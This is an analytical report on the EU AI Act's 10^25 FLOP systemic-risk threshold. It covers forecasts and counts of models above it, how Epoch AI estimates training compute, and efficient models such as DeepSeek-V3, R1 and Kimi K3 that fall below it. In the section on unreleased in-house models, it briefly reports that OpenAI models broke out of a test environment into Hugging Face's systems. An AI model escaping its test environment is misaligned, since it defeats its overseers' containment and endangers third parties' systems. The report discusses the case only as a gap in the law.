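Training 2,007 models at the minimum of 10^25 FLOP each would take about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, a size xAI was the first to reach in July 2024, can do about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. About sixteen such clusters could therefore train that many models in a year if they did nothing else, which is physically conceivable. But it's hard to see who would want some 2,000 separately trained large models, since most companies that need one can adapt an existing model for a tiny fraction of the cost.

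The low end has the opposite problem, because the count was already above 25 in April 2025, months before the first of the chart's three dates. Almost any count in 2026 would fall between the two ends, so the chart deserves very little weight as a forecast, though it does show how little the early data could rule out.

In their July 2025 statement, the drafters of the code's safety chapter wrote that estimates suggested "hundreds of such models within a few years", and urged the Commission to keep the upper tier small by means such as changing the threshold. The claim is vague, but it fits the middle of Kumar and Manning's range if "a few years" means up to the end of 2028. Only the more extreme projections would support it as a forecast for 2026. By spring 2026, the numbers being discussed were smaller. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*,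 an article for the news service MLex, wrote of tens of models passing the threshold in the coming months.

### What counts as one model?

The three numerical forecasts all rely on Epoch AI's data, so they are less independent than they look. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, also co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study, and Alexander Erben, the study's lead author, commented on a draft of Epoch AI's projection. If Epoch AI has missed a group of models, such as Chinese ones whose developers publish little, all three forecasts start too low. They also all assume that training runs will keep growing roughly as before.

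Epoch AI counts each new training run above the threshold as one model. GPT-4o counts once, however many times OpenAI updated it. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one model because the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP follows a similar rule and doesn't count the many variants of Llama 3.1 405B separately. Counting every named release would give a far higher number.

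The Commission's approach is similar in that it doesn't treat different stages of a model's development as different models, according to its March 2025 questions and answers. But the Act's count is cumulative, so a model with a main run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and 2 × 10^24 FLOP of later training is over the legal threshold, although neither run exceeds it alone. Epoch AI's definition, taken literally, would exclude that model.

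Epoch AI's projection and its list are also not directly comparable. The projection extrapolates the number of notable models in its database that have a compute estimate, which was 44 out of 70 in 2023. For the list, Epoch AI also infers the compute of models whose developers disclose nothing, partly from their benchmark scores. The list could therefore exceed the projection simply because it includes more models from such developers.

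All three forecasts also count every model worldwide that has ever crossed the threshold. The Act's upper tier is narrower, since it leaves out models that are not on the EU market and any whose providers successfully contest the classification. The forecasts therefore include models that the AI Office would not have to oversee, such as a Chinese model that nobody offers in Europe. None of the three covers the number of companies, which was half of Clark's prediction.

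## How many models have crossed the threshold?

By mid-2025, developers had announced about 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. This is still the best public count, and most of the forecasts also use Epoch's data. There seems to be no comparable total for late 2026. Most developers don't publish their training compute, and the Commission, which should know more than anyone else, has released no figures.

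### The counts since 2024

In April 2024, Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) listed 81 models above 10^23 FLOP. Only a few had reached 10^25, and the largest were GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. That July, Heim and Koessler named four models that had reached 10^25, but only Inflection-2 had an officially reported figure for training compute.

| Date | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Source |
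|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | A few | Rahman and colleagues |
| July 2024 | 1 officially reported, 3 estimated | Heim and Koessler |
| April 2025 | About 30 | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, citing Epoch AI's data |
| Mid-2025 | 33, plus 22 doubtful cases | Epoch AI |
| November 2026 | Still the mid-2025 list | Epoch AI |

The table exaggerates the growth. Going by release dates, about 15 models on the mid-2025 list were already public at the end of July 2024, including Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and the Chinese model GLM-4. Heim and Koessler named only four because few people had good estimates for the rest. Counting all of these roughly 15 models, the total slightly more than doubled over the next eleven months, which is fast but much slower than a jump from four to 33.

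Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists roughly two new models a month during 2024. The mid-2025 list has about 17 for 2024 and about a dozen for the first half of 2025. If developers had kept adding between one and a half and two a month, the total would be between 60 and 70 by December 2026. This is only an extrapolation, and there are reasons to think it could be too high or too low.

The estimate could be too low because computing power has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s in 2024 to 1.7 million in 2025. A 10^25 FLOP training run is a small project for a company of that size. The estimate could also be too high, because companies may prefer to use the extra compute for a few very large runs, or for further training of existing models, which Epoch AI doesn't count as new models.

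Developers have also become less open. In a 2026 summary of its findings, Epoch AI still lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though it had already written about that run in its September 2025 newsletter (Epoch AI, 2025). Epoch AI also reports in the summary that the compute used to train leading language models is growing about fivefold a year, so somebody has probably trained a larger model since then without publishing enough for outsiders to tell.

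Epoch AI's public database covers more than 3,700 models and gains new ones every week, but a search for entries above 10^25 FLOP misses models that have no numerical compute estimate. Eight of the 33 models on the mid-2025 list have none, so a search would have found only 25. The missing models include OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the best at the time. A count from the database in late 2026 would probably have the same gap, and a wider one if developers now disclose less.

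Newer models still come without training compute figures. The European Parliamentary Research Service (March 2026) gave GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples of general-purpose models but did not say which are in the systemic-risk tier.

### How Epoch AI makes its estimates

To find candidates, Epoch AI went through all the recent releases of seven companies known to have enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. It also looked briefly at other developers in its database and at the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

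To find lesser-known developers, Epoch AI searched leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as the weakest of three models known to be at or above the threshold: the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. For Chinese leaderboards, it lowered the bar to the scores of models known to be just under 10^25 FLOP. This kind of search can miss a model that used a great deal of compute but performed poorly, and it will certainly miss an unannounced one. Rahman and colleagues admitted that they did not know how many large models had "flown under the radar".

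Epoch AI then estimated each candidate's training compute. Where the developer had published the number of parameters and the amount of training data, as with Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and Huawei's Pangu Ultra, it based its estimate on the product of the two. For GPT-4, it used the hardware and the length of the training run. For Mistral Large, it began by dividing the known training cost by the price that Scaleway, a French cloud company, charges for chips. Cost figures can be very imprecise. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", from which Epoch AI estimated a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, almost a factor of ten.

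Some developers published nothing that would support a calculation of this kind. For their language models, Epoch AI inferred the compute from benchmark scores:

1. It collected scores on several benchmarks, both for the model in question and for models with known training compute.
2. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-shaped curve relating training compute to score.
3. It read off the compute that would normally produce the model's score on each benchmark, and took the median.

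Newer models get better scores from the same compute. Epoch AI tried to allow for this by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It did not use the method for reasoning models such as o1, which spend extra computation on each answer and so may score higher than their training compute would suggest.

Epoch AI tested the method by leaving some models with known compute out of the curve-fitting and then estimating their compute. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0.

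| Model left out | Actual training compute (FLOP) | Estimate from benchmarks (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

The two models just under the threshold matter more here than the average. Llama 3 70B and Qwen-2.5 72B were both below 10^25 FLOP, but the method put both above it. This suggests that the method can't reliably classify models within a factor of two or three of the threshold, though two cases don't prove a bias.

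Two models on the list, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, have benchmark-based estimates of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If those estimates are too high by the average error, both models are below the threshold. Epoch AI has some other evidence for Claude 3 Opus, whose training compute it describes as known to be similar to GPT-4's.

### How much of the list is guesswork

Epoch AI gives each of the 33 models one of three confidence labels.

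| Label | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High precision | 9 | Llama 3.1 405B, Grok-3, Nemotron-4 340B, Pangu Ultra |
| Low precision | 14 | GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large 2 |
| Speculative | 10 | o1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4, Sora |

Fewer than a third of the entries are based on solid figures, and nearly a third are speculative. Without the speculative entries, the mid-2025 total would be 23. If all 22 doubtful cases were really above the threshold, the total would be 55.

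The labels describe how well Epoch AI knows a model's training compute, though, so a model with a very uncertain estimate can still be clearly over the threshold. Claude Opus 4 is labelled speculative, but Epoch AI's range for it runs from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so even the low end is five times the threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro is probably over the threshold too, because Google had the hardware to use much more than 10^25 FLOP and Gemini 1.5 Pro was probably above that level already.

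GLM-4's estimate is labelled high precision, but at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP it is so close to the threshold that a modest error could put the model below it. Epoch AI's wider database uses different labels, and the best of them, "Confident", means only that an estimate should be accurate within a factor of three. Of the nine high-precision entries on the list, only Llama 3.1 405B, Grok-3 and Llama 4 Behemoth exceed the threshold by more than that factor. This margin is probably too wide for models with published parameter and token counts, because the simple formula is usually much more accurate for them.

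The least convincing entries are three video generators: OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3. Video models have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, which was reportedly trained with slightly under 10^25 FLOP. Users preferred the output of Sora and Veo 2 to Movie Gen's, and OpenAI and Google had plenty of hardware, so Epoch AI concluded that the two companies had probably used more compute. That's a reasonable guess, but better methods or data could also explain why users preferred their models. Two Chinese video generators, Kling and Seedance, also perform well, and Epoch AI put them among the 22 doubtful cases.

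Epoch AI counts both Inflection-2 and Inflection-2.5, but it is possible that neither model legally crossed the threshold. Inflection AI reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2 and wrote that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute. On Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. But Inflection-2.5 beats Inflection-2 on a range of benchmarks, so Epoch AI assumed it used at least as much compute as the older model. Epoch AI's list starts at exactly 10^25 FLOP, while the Act requires *more* than 10^25.

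Even with these possible errors, the mid-2025 total was in the dozens. It is unlikely to have been as low as 15 or as high as 60, because that would require many errors in the same direction.

### Training runs, models and companies

People who quote these totals often confuse the number of training runs, released models, models on the EU market and companies behind them, though these numbers can be very different.

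Nobody outside the companies knows how many training runs have passed 10^25 FLOP. Developers abandon some runs and train some models only for research. Epoch AI calculates that a company with the equivalent of a million H100s could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale runs at once. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, which at 40% utilisation could in theory perform 10^25 operations in about four hours. OpenAI needs much of that capacity to serve its users, and no single run would use all of it. Even so, the number of runs above the threshold could be many times the number of models the public hears about.

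Released models are easier to count, but the total depends on what counts as a new model. Epoch AI and the Commission generally don't count variants of one base model separately if they come from the same developer. The 2025 guidelines have a separate rule for companies that modify someone else's model. But Epoch AI doesn't seem to apply its own rule strictly. It counts o1 and o3 separately, though it says they are probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If OpenAI made them by further training GPT-4o, which is already on the list, they shouldn't add to the total.

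The list also includes Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta had announced but not released. Meta was still training the model, and Epoch AI's estimate of 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP was provisional.

The number on the EU market must be lower than the worldwide number, though it is hard to know by how much. Two models on the list are from Mistral, a French company that sells to European customers. Four are Chinese: ByteDance's Doubao-pro, Huawei's Pangu Ultra, and GLM-4 and GLM-4-Plus from the start-up Zhipu AI. Another, Metabrain, belongs to the Saudi oil company Aramco. The Act places no duties on the developers of these last five models if they have never offered them in the EU, however much compute they used.

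American models usually reach Europe, though sometimes late. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, writes that some of the most advanced models might launch in the EU a few weeks after other markets while companies complete their compliance work. A delay of a few weeks hardly affects a yearly count.

The cumulative total also includes models no longer in use. OpenAI removed the original GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, but the model will stay on Epoch AI's list. The AI Office's workload depends more on the models companies currently offer.

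As for companies, 12 developers account for all 33 models.

| Developer | Models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 |
| Google | 6 |
| Anthropic | 5 |
| Inflection AI, Meta, Mistral, xAI, Zhipu AI | 2 each |
| Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia | 1 each |

Three American companies made 19 of the 33 models. This makes the AI Office's job easier than the number of models suggests, because the office deals with fewer organisations, and each can use much the same safety procedures, security measures and compliance staff for all of its models. It still has to consider the risks of each model.

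### Models that stay inside the company

Some of the most capable models never reach customers, or reach them only after months of internal use. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased AI models, calls this a structural gap. Its main example is from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had not released the models, so lawyers could argue about whether the duties on testing, security and incident reporting applied to them.

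The gap is narrower for a model that a company has put to regular use. Under Recital 97, a provider also places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Models used purely for internal processes are exempt if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's questions and answers.

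Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and uses it only to write its own software. If its engineers in Paris use it every day, the company probably can't rely on the exemption. If the model is still in testing, the research exclusion probably applies. The Act defines putting a system into service in terms of use in the EU, so a developer that uses the model only in California may have no duties under the Act until it prepares a European release.

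The counts can't include unreleased models because neither Epoch AI nor anyone else outside the companies can see them. The AI Office may learn of some, since a provider that plans to sell a model in the EU is supposed to notify the Commission well before release. The office has no similar way of learning about a model that its developer plans to keep in-house.

### What the Commission has published

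Article 52 requires providers to notify the Commission of models that meet the threshold, and requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models. These duties should make most of this estimation unnecessary. Both are still in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, but by early December 2026 the Commission did not appear to have published the list or the number of notifications.

*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a page on the European Commission's help site for the Act, says that the AI Office has been receiving information from providers since 2025 and discussing compliance with them. The page adds that "most of the relevant providers" have signed the code of practice, but doesn't give their number or names.

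The AI Office also seems to have its own working list of providers with systemic-risk models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. He says providers with systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, so the office had almost certainly already identified them.

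Huxiu reports that the requests went to leading developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and to more than 30 other AI suppliers, but those suppliers do not necessarily have systemic-risk models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises a Euractiv report, attributes the figure to separate requests about copyright. That version is more plausible, since the copyright duties apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, large or small. According to the same summary, the Commission did not name the companies that received the security questions, and it left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them.

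In August 2025 the Commission published the full list of companies that had signed the code of practice, according to IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies signed up to Code* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority. The list shows which large developers have promised to follow the code, but not how many models or companies are in the systemic-risk tier. Companies with only small models can also sign, and the safety chapter then has no practical effect on them. Meta refused to sign, Bertuzzi notes, although Llama 3.1 405B is one of the clearest cases of a model above the threshold. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

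The Act's transition period makes the public information even less useful. Almost every model on Epoch AI's list came out before August 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to make those models comply. The models the AI Office can now fully enforce the rules against are mostly newer, and nobody has published a count of them.

### How the forecasts are doing

Since the forecasts cover models worldwide, the fair comparison is with Epoch AI's worldwide total.

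The Joint Research Centre study's upper figure of 2,007 models by August 2026 can already be rejected. There were 33 models in mid-2025, so developers would have had to release about 140 new ones a month to reach it, compared with about two a month before then. The study's prediction of "hundreds of models by 2026" is very probably wrong too, since reaching even 200 by the end of the year would have required more than nine new models a month.

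Kumar and Manning's forecast of 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028 can't be judged yet, and the only newer count came out about two months after their paper. If developers kept adding one and a half to two models a month, the total would reach about 95 to 115 by the end of 2028, near the bottom of the forecast range. Reaching their median of 165 would require faster growth, which they predicted. Cheaper computation makes that plausible, but the published counts end too early to show whether growth has sped up.

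Epoch AI's projection is harder to score. Its median scenario implied about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025. The full list has 33, but the projection covers only models with a numerical compute estimate, so the comparable figure is 25. At 10^26 FLOP, the list had just two models: Grok-3 and, on a speculative estimate, Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI projected about ten by the start of 2026, which would have required a fivefold increase in about half a year. That isn't impossible, given how many companies were building large clusters, but there is no public count to check it against.

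Clark's prediction that the EU would regulate far more than it anticipated has been largely accurate for the number of models. Officials had two models in mind in December 2023, and 18 months later about 33 worldwide had crossed the threshold. Even if a third of those were never sold in Europe, the rest would be about ten times the number officials expected.

The evidence is weaker for companies. The 12 developers on Epoch AI's list are within the 5 to 15 that the drafters of the code's safety chapter assumed, even counting any that don't operate in the EU. There are probably more by now, since Kling's developer, Kuaishou, is not among the 12 and a training run of this size costs less every year. But no public source shows that well over 15 providers have such models on the EU market.

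## Has more efficient training let powerful models stay below the threshold?

More efficient training has let powerful models stay below the threshold, although these models are usually some months behind the best. In the clearest case, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in December 2024 that was about as good as GPT-4o and took a third of 10^25 FLOP to train. By 2026, models trained with less than half of 10^25 FLOP could do far more than GPT-4 could in 2023. But by then the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download, were trained with about 10^25 FLOP or probably more.

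### The prediction and the reply

Google raised the efficiency problem before the Act's negotiators settled on a threshold. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) gives the fullest version of the argument. Sara Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, an AI developer that turned her essay into a policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*.

Hooker called fixed thresholds "likely to fail" because the relationship between compute and performance changes so quickly. Developers can train on less data if it is cleaner. Techniques applied after the main training run add a lot of ability for little compute. One is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's outputs. A new architecture could change that relationship altogether and make existing thresholds irrelevant.

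Her main evidence was a public leaderboard of open models. In two years, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77%. She also pointed out that Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, easily beat Falcon-180B.

These comparisons somewhat overstate the problem because they are based on parameter counts, while the Act's threshold is based on training compute. Falcon-180B has more than 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, but Meta trained Llama 3 8B on far more text. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3 8B took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, about a fifth of the usual figure for Falcon-180B. That is still a large reduction for models released less than a year apart.

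Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that a threshold gives developers one more reason to use less compute, and that US export controls on chips had already given Chinese companies a strong one. Later evidence supports the point about export controls. In 2026, the president of Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, said that it couldn't simply add compute and so had to concentrate on research and efficiency (Fortune, 2026). There is little sign that the EU threshold has led developers to use less compute.

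Replying directly to Hooker, Heim and Koessler accept that efficiency weakens the link between a given amount of compute and a given level of risk. But they expect this to happen gradually and think her essay overlooks the threshold's role as a first filter.

Their best argument is that the companies with the largest clusters can also use better methods, and can combine them with more compute than anyone else has. New and possibly dangerous capabilities should therefore appear first in very large models, which a compute threshold catches. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, makes this argument and notes that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

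New leading models no longer always use more training compute than their predecessors. OpenAI used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, because it focused on the later stages of training a smaller model. Both models were probably still above the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

A more serious limit is that the argument only covers a capability's first appearance. A model that could help someone build a weapon could still do so after a better model comes out. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, points out that regulators have to lower the threshold if developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute.

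### How fast is algorithmic progress?

Researchers use the term "algorithmic progress" for improvements in methods and data that let developers reach the same capability with less training compute. They usually express it as a factor per year. If the factor is three, a capability that takes 9 units of compute to reach today would take 3 next year and 1 the year after.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Range |
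|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | None given | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | 60 | None given |

Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) summarises their result: the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The table converts those times into yearly factors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a yearly factor of 2 to 6, from a 2024 study. Epoch AI's May 2025 range summarised existing estimates and was not a new measurement.

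*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale and treats a model's capability as the sum of two parts. One part grows with the logarithm of training compute, at 0.168 units for each natural-log step. The other is the quality of the methods and data, which rose by 0.297 units a year. The compute that a year of better methods can replace is therefore:

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

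With other groups of models, the same method gives anything from 1 to 50.

The highest figure is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that campaigns against the development of superhuman AI. For each level of capability, the paper fits a line through the models that set a new low for the compute needed to reach it. This is close to what matters for a threshold, since it measures how quickly later developers can match a known result with less compute. But each line has only a few points, and the average depends on subjective weights.

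Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, is now much less sure of these numbers. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), his best guess for all training, including post-training, is tenfold progress a year, but he says that guess could easily change. Progress is hard to measure because companies publish little about compute and tune their models to do well on benchmarks. His 2024 method also assumed that every lab's methods were equally good at any one time, which is false and could have made the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. As a sanity check, he points out that tenfold yearly progress would make DeepSeek's 2024 model a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, though the two designs don't look that different.

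Ho thinks better data, including data that larger models produce, explains much of the gap. DistilBERT, an early model distilled from a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's ability for about 3% of the compute. Such savings fit the reply to Hooker fairly well, because somebody has to train the larger model first.

Efficiency gains also seem to depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern language models with an older design, the LSTM. For very small models, the innovations it tested reduced the compute needed by a combined factor of only about 8, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 for a decade of progress at the largest scales. If that pattern holds, a rate of progress measured on large models is too high for small ones. The experiments were tiny, though, and the extrapolation from them covers five powers of ten.

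A threefold gain in training efficiency each year is a reasonable, fairly cautious assumption for a worked example, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

### Two trends that call for opposite changes

The Act's negotiators agreed on 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. At threefold progress, a model as capable as one trained with that much compute then would need, in December 2026:

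10^25 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP

Epoch AI's range of 1.8 to 5.3 gives anything from 1.7 × 10^24 down to 6.7 × 10^22.

Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest training runs was growing 4.6-fold a year, or about 97-fold over three years. The largest run in December 2023 was probably Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. On this trend, the largest in December 2026 would use about 4.9 × 10^27 FLOP.

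The threshold would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP in 2026 to cover every model at least as capable as a 10^25 FLOP model was in 2023. It would have to rise to about 9.7 × 10^26 FLOP to stay at a fifth of the largest training run, as it was in 2023, and so cover only the models closest to that run. These two figures differ by a factor of 2,600. The actual threshold of 10^25 FLOP lies between them, so it is too high for the first purpose and too low for the second.

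The upper figure is less certain because nobody outside the companies has seen a run of 4.9 × 10^27 FLOP. The largest known run is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is ten times Gemini Ultra's rather than the 97 times the upper figure implies. The trend predicted a factor of about 11 by July 2025, when Grok 4 came out, so growth was on schedule until then, but it is unclear what has happened since. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the largest runs of 2026 at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is probably too low, since Grok 4 had already passed that a year earlier.

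Growth in training compute may well have slowed. In February 2026, Epoch AI wrote that models had improved over the previous year without much increase in training compute. But Anthropic could pay for a run of 4.9 × 10^27 FLOP, which would cost about $3.4 billion at about $7 million per 10^25 FLOP. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The same budget also has to cover experiments and serving customers.

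Even if Grok 4 is still the largest training run, a threshold set at a fifth of its compute would be 10^26 FLOP, about 270 times the lower figure. Meeting the two aims would therefore still require moving the threshold in opposite directions.

Heim and Koessler note that better methods let smaller companies and universities train capable models, so lowering the threshold as efficiency improves would also put heavy duties on more and more of them. They therefore treat efficiency as an argument for raising the threshold as well as for lowering it. They add that the rate of algorithmic progress is only an upper limit on how fast the threshold might need to fall, since society may learn to cope with a given level of capability.

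### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard formula gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

V3's training total of 3.3 × 10^24 operations is a third of the threshold and is consistent with the hardware figures. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. To reach that total, each chip had to perform about 3.3 × 10^14 operations a second. This is a third of the H100's peak speed for 16-bit numbers, and V3 used faster 8-bit arithmetic for part of the work, so the claim doesn't require exceptional engineering. The widely quoted cost of about $5.6 million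 assumes $2 per chip-hour and excludes staff and earlier experiments.

DeepSeek-V3 is best compared with Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta published its figures too. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek tested both models before fine-tuning, and V3 did better on most benchmarks, especially in mathematics and programming. Meta had used more than 11 times as much compute to train Llama. The 10^25 FLOP threshold would therefore put the weaker model in the systemic-risk tier and leave out the stronger one, although they were released only five months apart.

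After fine-tuning, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were then among the leading models. Epoch AI estimates that those two models were each trained with nearly 4 × 10^25 FLOP, but it based the estimates partly on benchmark scores, so the true figures could be much lower. Even if they are, V3 was ahead of the trend. If training efficiency triples each year, a model trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in December 2024 should only have matched one trained with 10^25 FLOP a year earlier.

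In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, made by training V3 further with reinforcement learning. *LLMs4All* (2025), another survey, describes R1's reasoning as on par with that of OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest models on the market. R1's total training compute includes the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used for V3, so it is very unlikely to have reached the threshold, because the extra training would have needed about twice as much compute as V3 itself.

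R1 is the best example so far of what Hooker predicted. It arguably had high-impact capabilities under Article 51, since it matched one of the most advanced models on that model's strongest tasks. On the Commission's reading of the Act, DeepSeek would still have had no duty to notify. The Act's duties only began to apply that August, so the lack of a notification duty had no legal effect at the time.

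### The open-weight models of 2026

The same formula works for several newer models. It covers only the main training run, so the cumulative compute counted under the Act is somewhat higher for each model.

| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | First half of 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
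| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | First half of 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 104 billion | Unknown | Over 10^25 if above 16 trillion tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 |

The figures for K2 come from *Kimi K2* (2025). Moonshot later trained K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images to make Kimi K2.5, which brought the total training compute to about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

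Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model when it came out, and *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* finds no other open-weight model close to it. It is also the open-weight model most likely to be over the threshold. If Moonshot used only as much data as it did for K2, the main training run would be about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. But DeepSeek now trains on more than 30 trillion tokens, and K3 would reach 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP if it were trained on 30 trillion.

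*Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* puts K3's gain in training efficiency over K2 at about 2.5 times, in almost exactly a year. Moonshot more than tripled the active parameters instead of using that gain to save compute, as the reply to Hooker would lead one to expect. Even so, Moonshot placed K3 behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5*.

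DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run was just below the threshold, and two trillion more tokens would have taken it over. DeepSeek also trained a specialist model for each of several fields and merged them into one, so the cumulative training compute is very probably above 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek says in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its reasoning results put it about three to six months behind the leading models.

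The two Flash models are better evidence for Hooker's argument because they are well below the threshold. V4-Flash was trained with a quarter of the threshold's compute. When given enough time to reason, it matches GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which came out only about half a year earlier, on reasoning tasks. It does worse than they do on factual knowledge and the hardest agent tasks.

Before fine-tuning, V4.1-Flash is about as good as V4-Pro with less than half the compute. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports results on par with leading closed models on most standard tests, including everyday programming and office work. The model still trails them on images and on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. The gap in science matters because expert knowledge is a large part of why people worry about biological or chemical misuse. Standard benchmarks probably make V4.1-Flash look closer to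 the best models than it is.

It is harder to tell whether the 2026 Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, are below the threshold, because there seems to be no public token count for them. Qwen-2.5 72B, from 2024, was below it at 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest model in the first Qwen3 release, in April 2025, has 22 billion active parameters. Training it took 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP if Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens, as it did for the small Qwen3-8B. A newer Qwen model trained on that many tokens would need about 46 billion active parameters to cross the threshold.

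Some American models are probably below the threshold too. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are, because they are small. This matters less in practice, since OpenAI has to meet the systemic-risk duties for its larger models anyway.

### Which models does the threshold miss?

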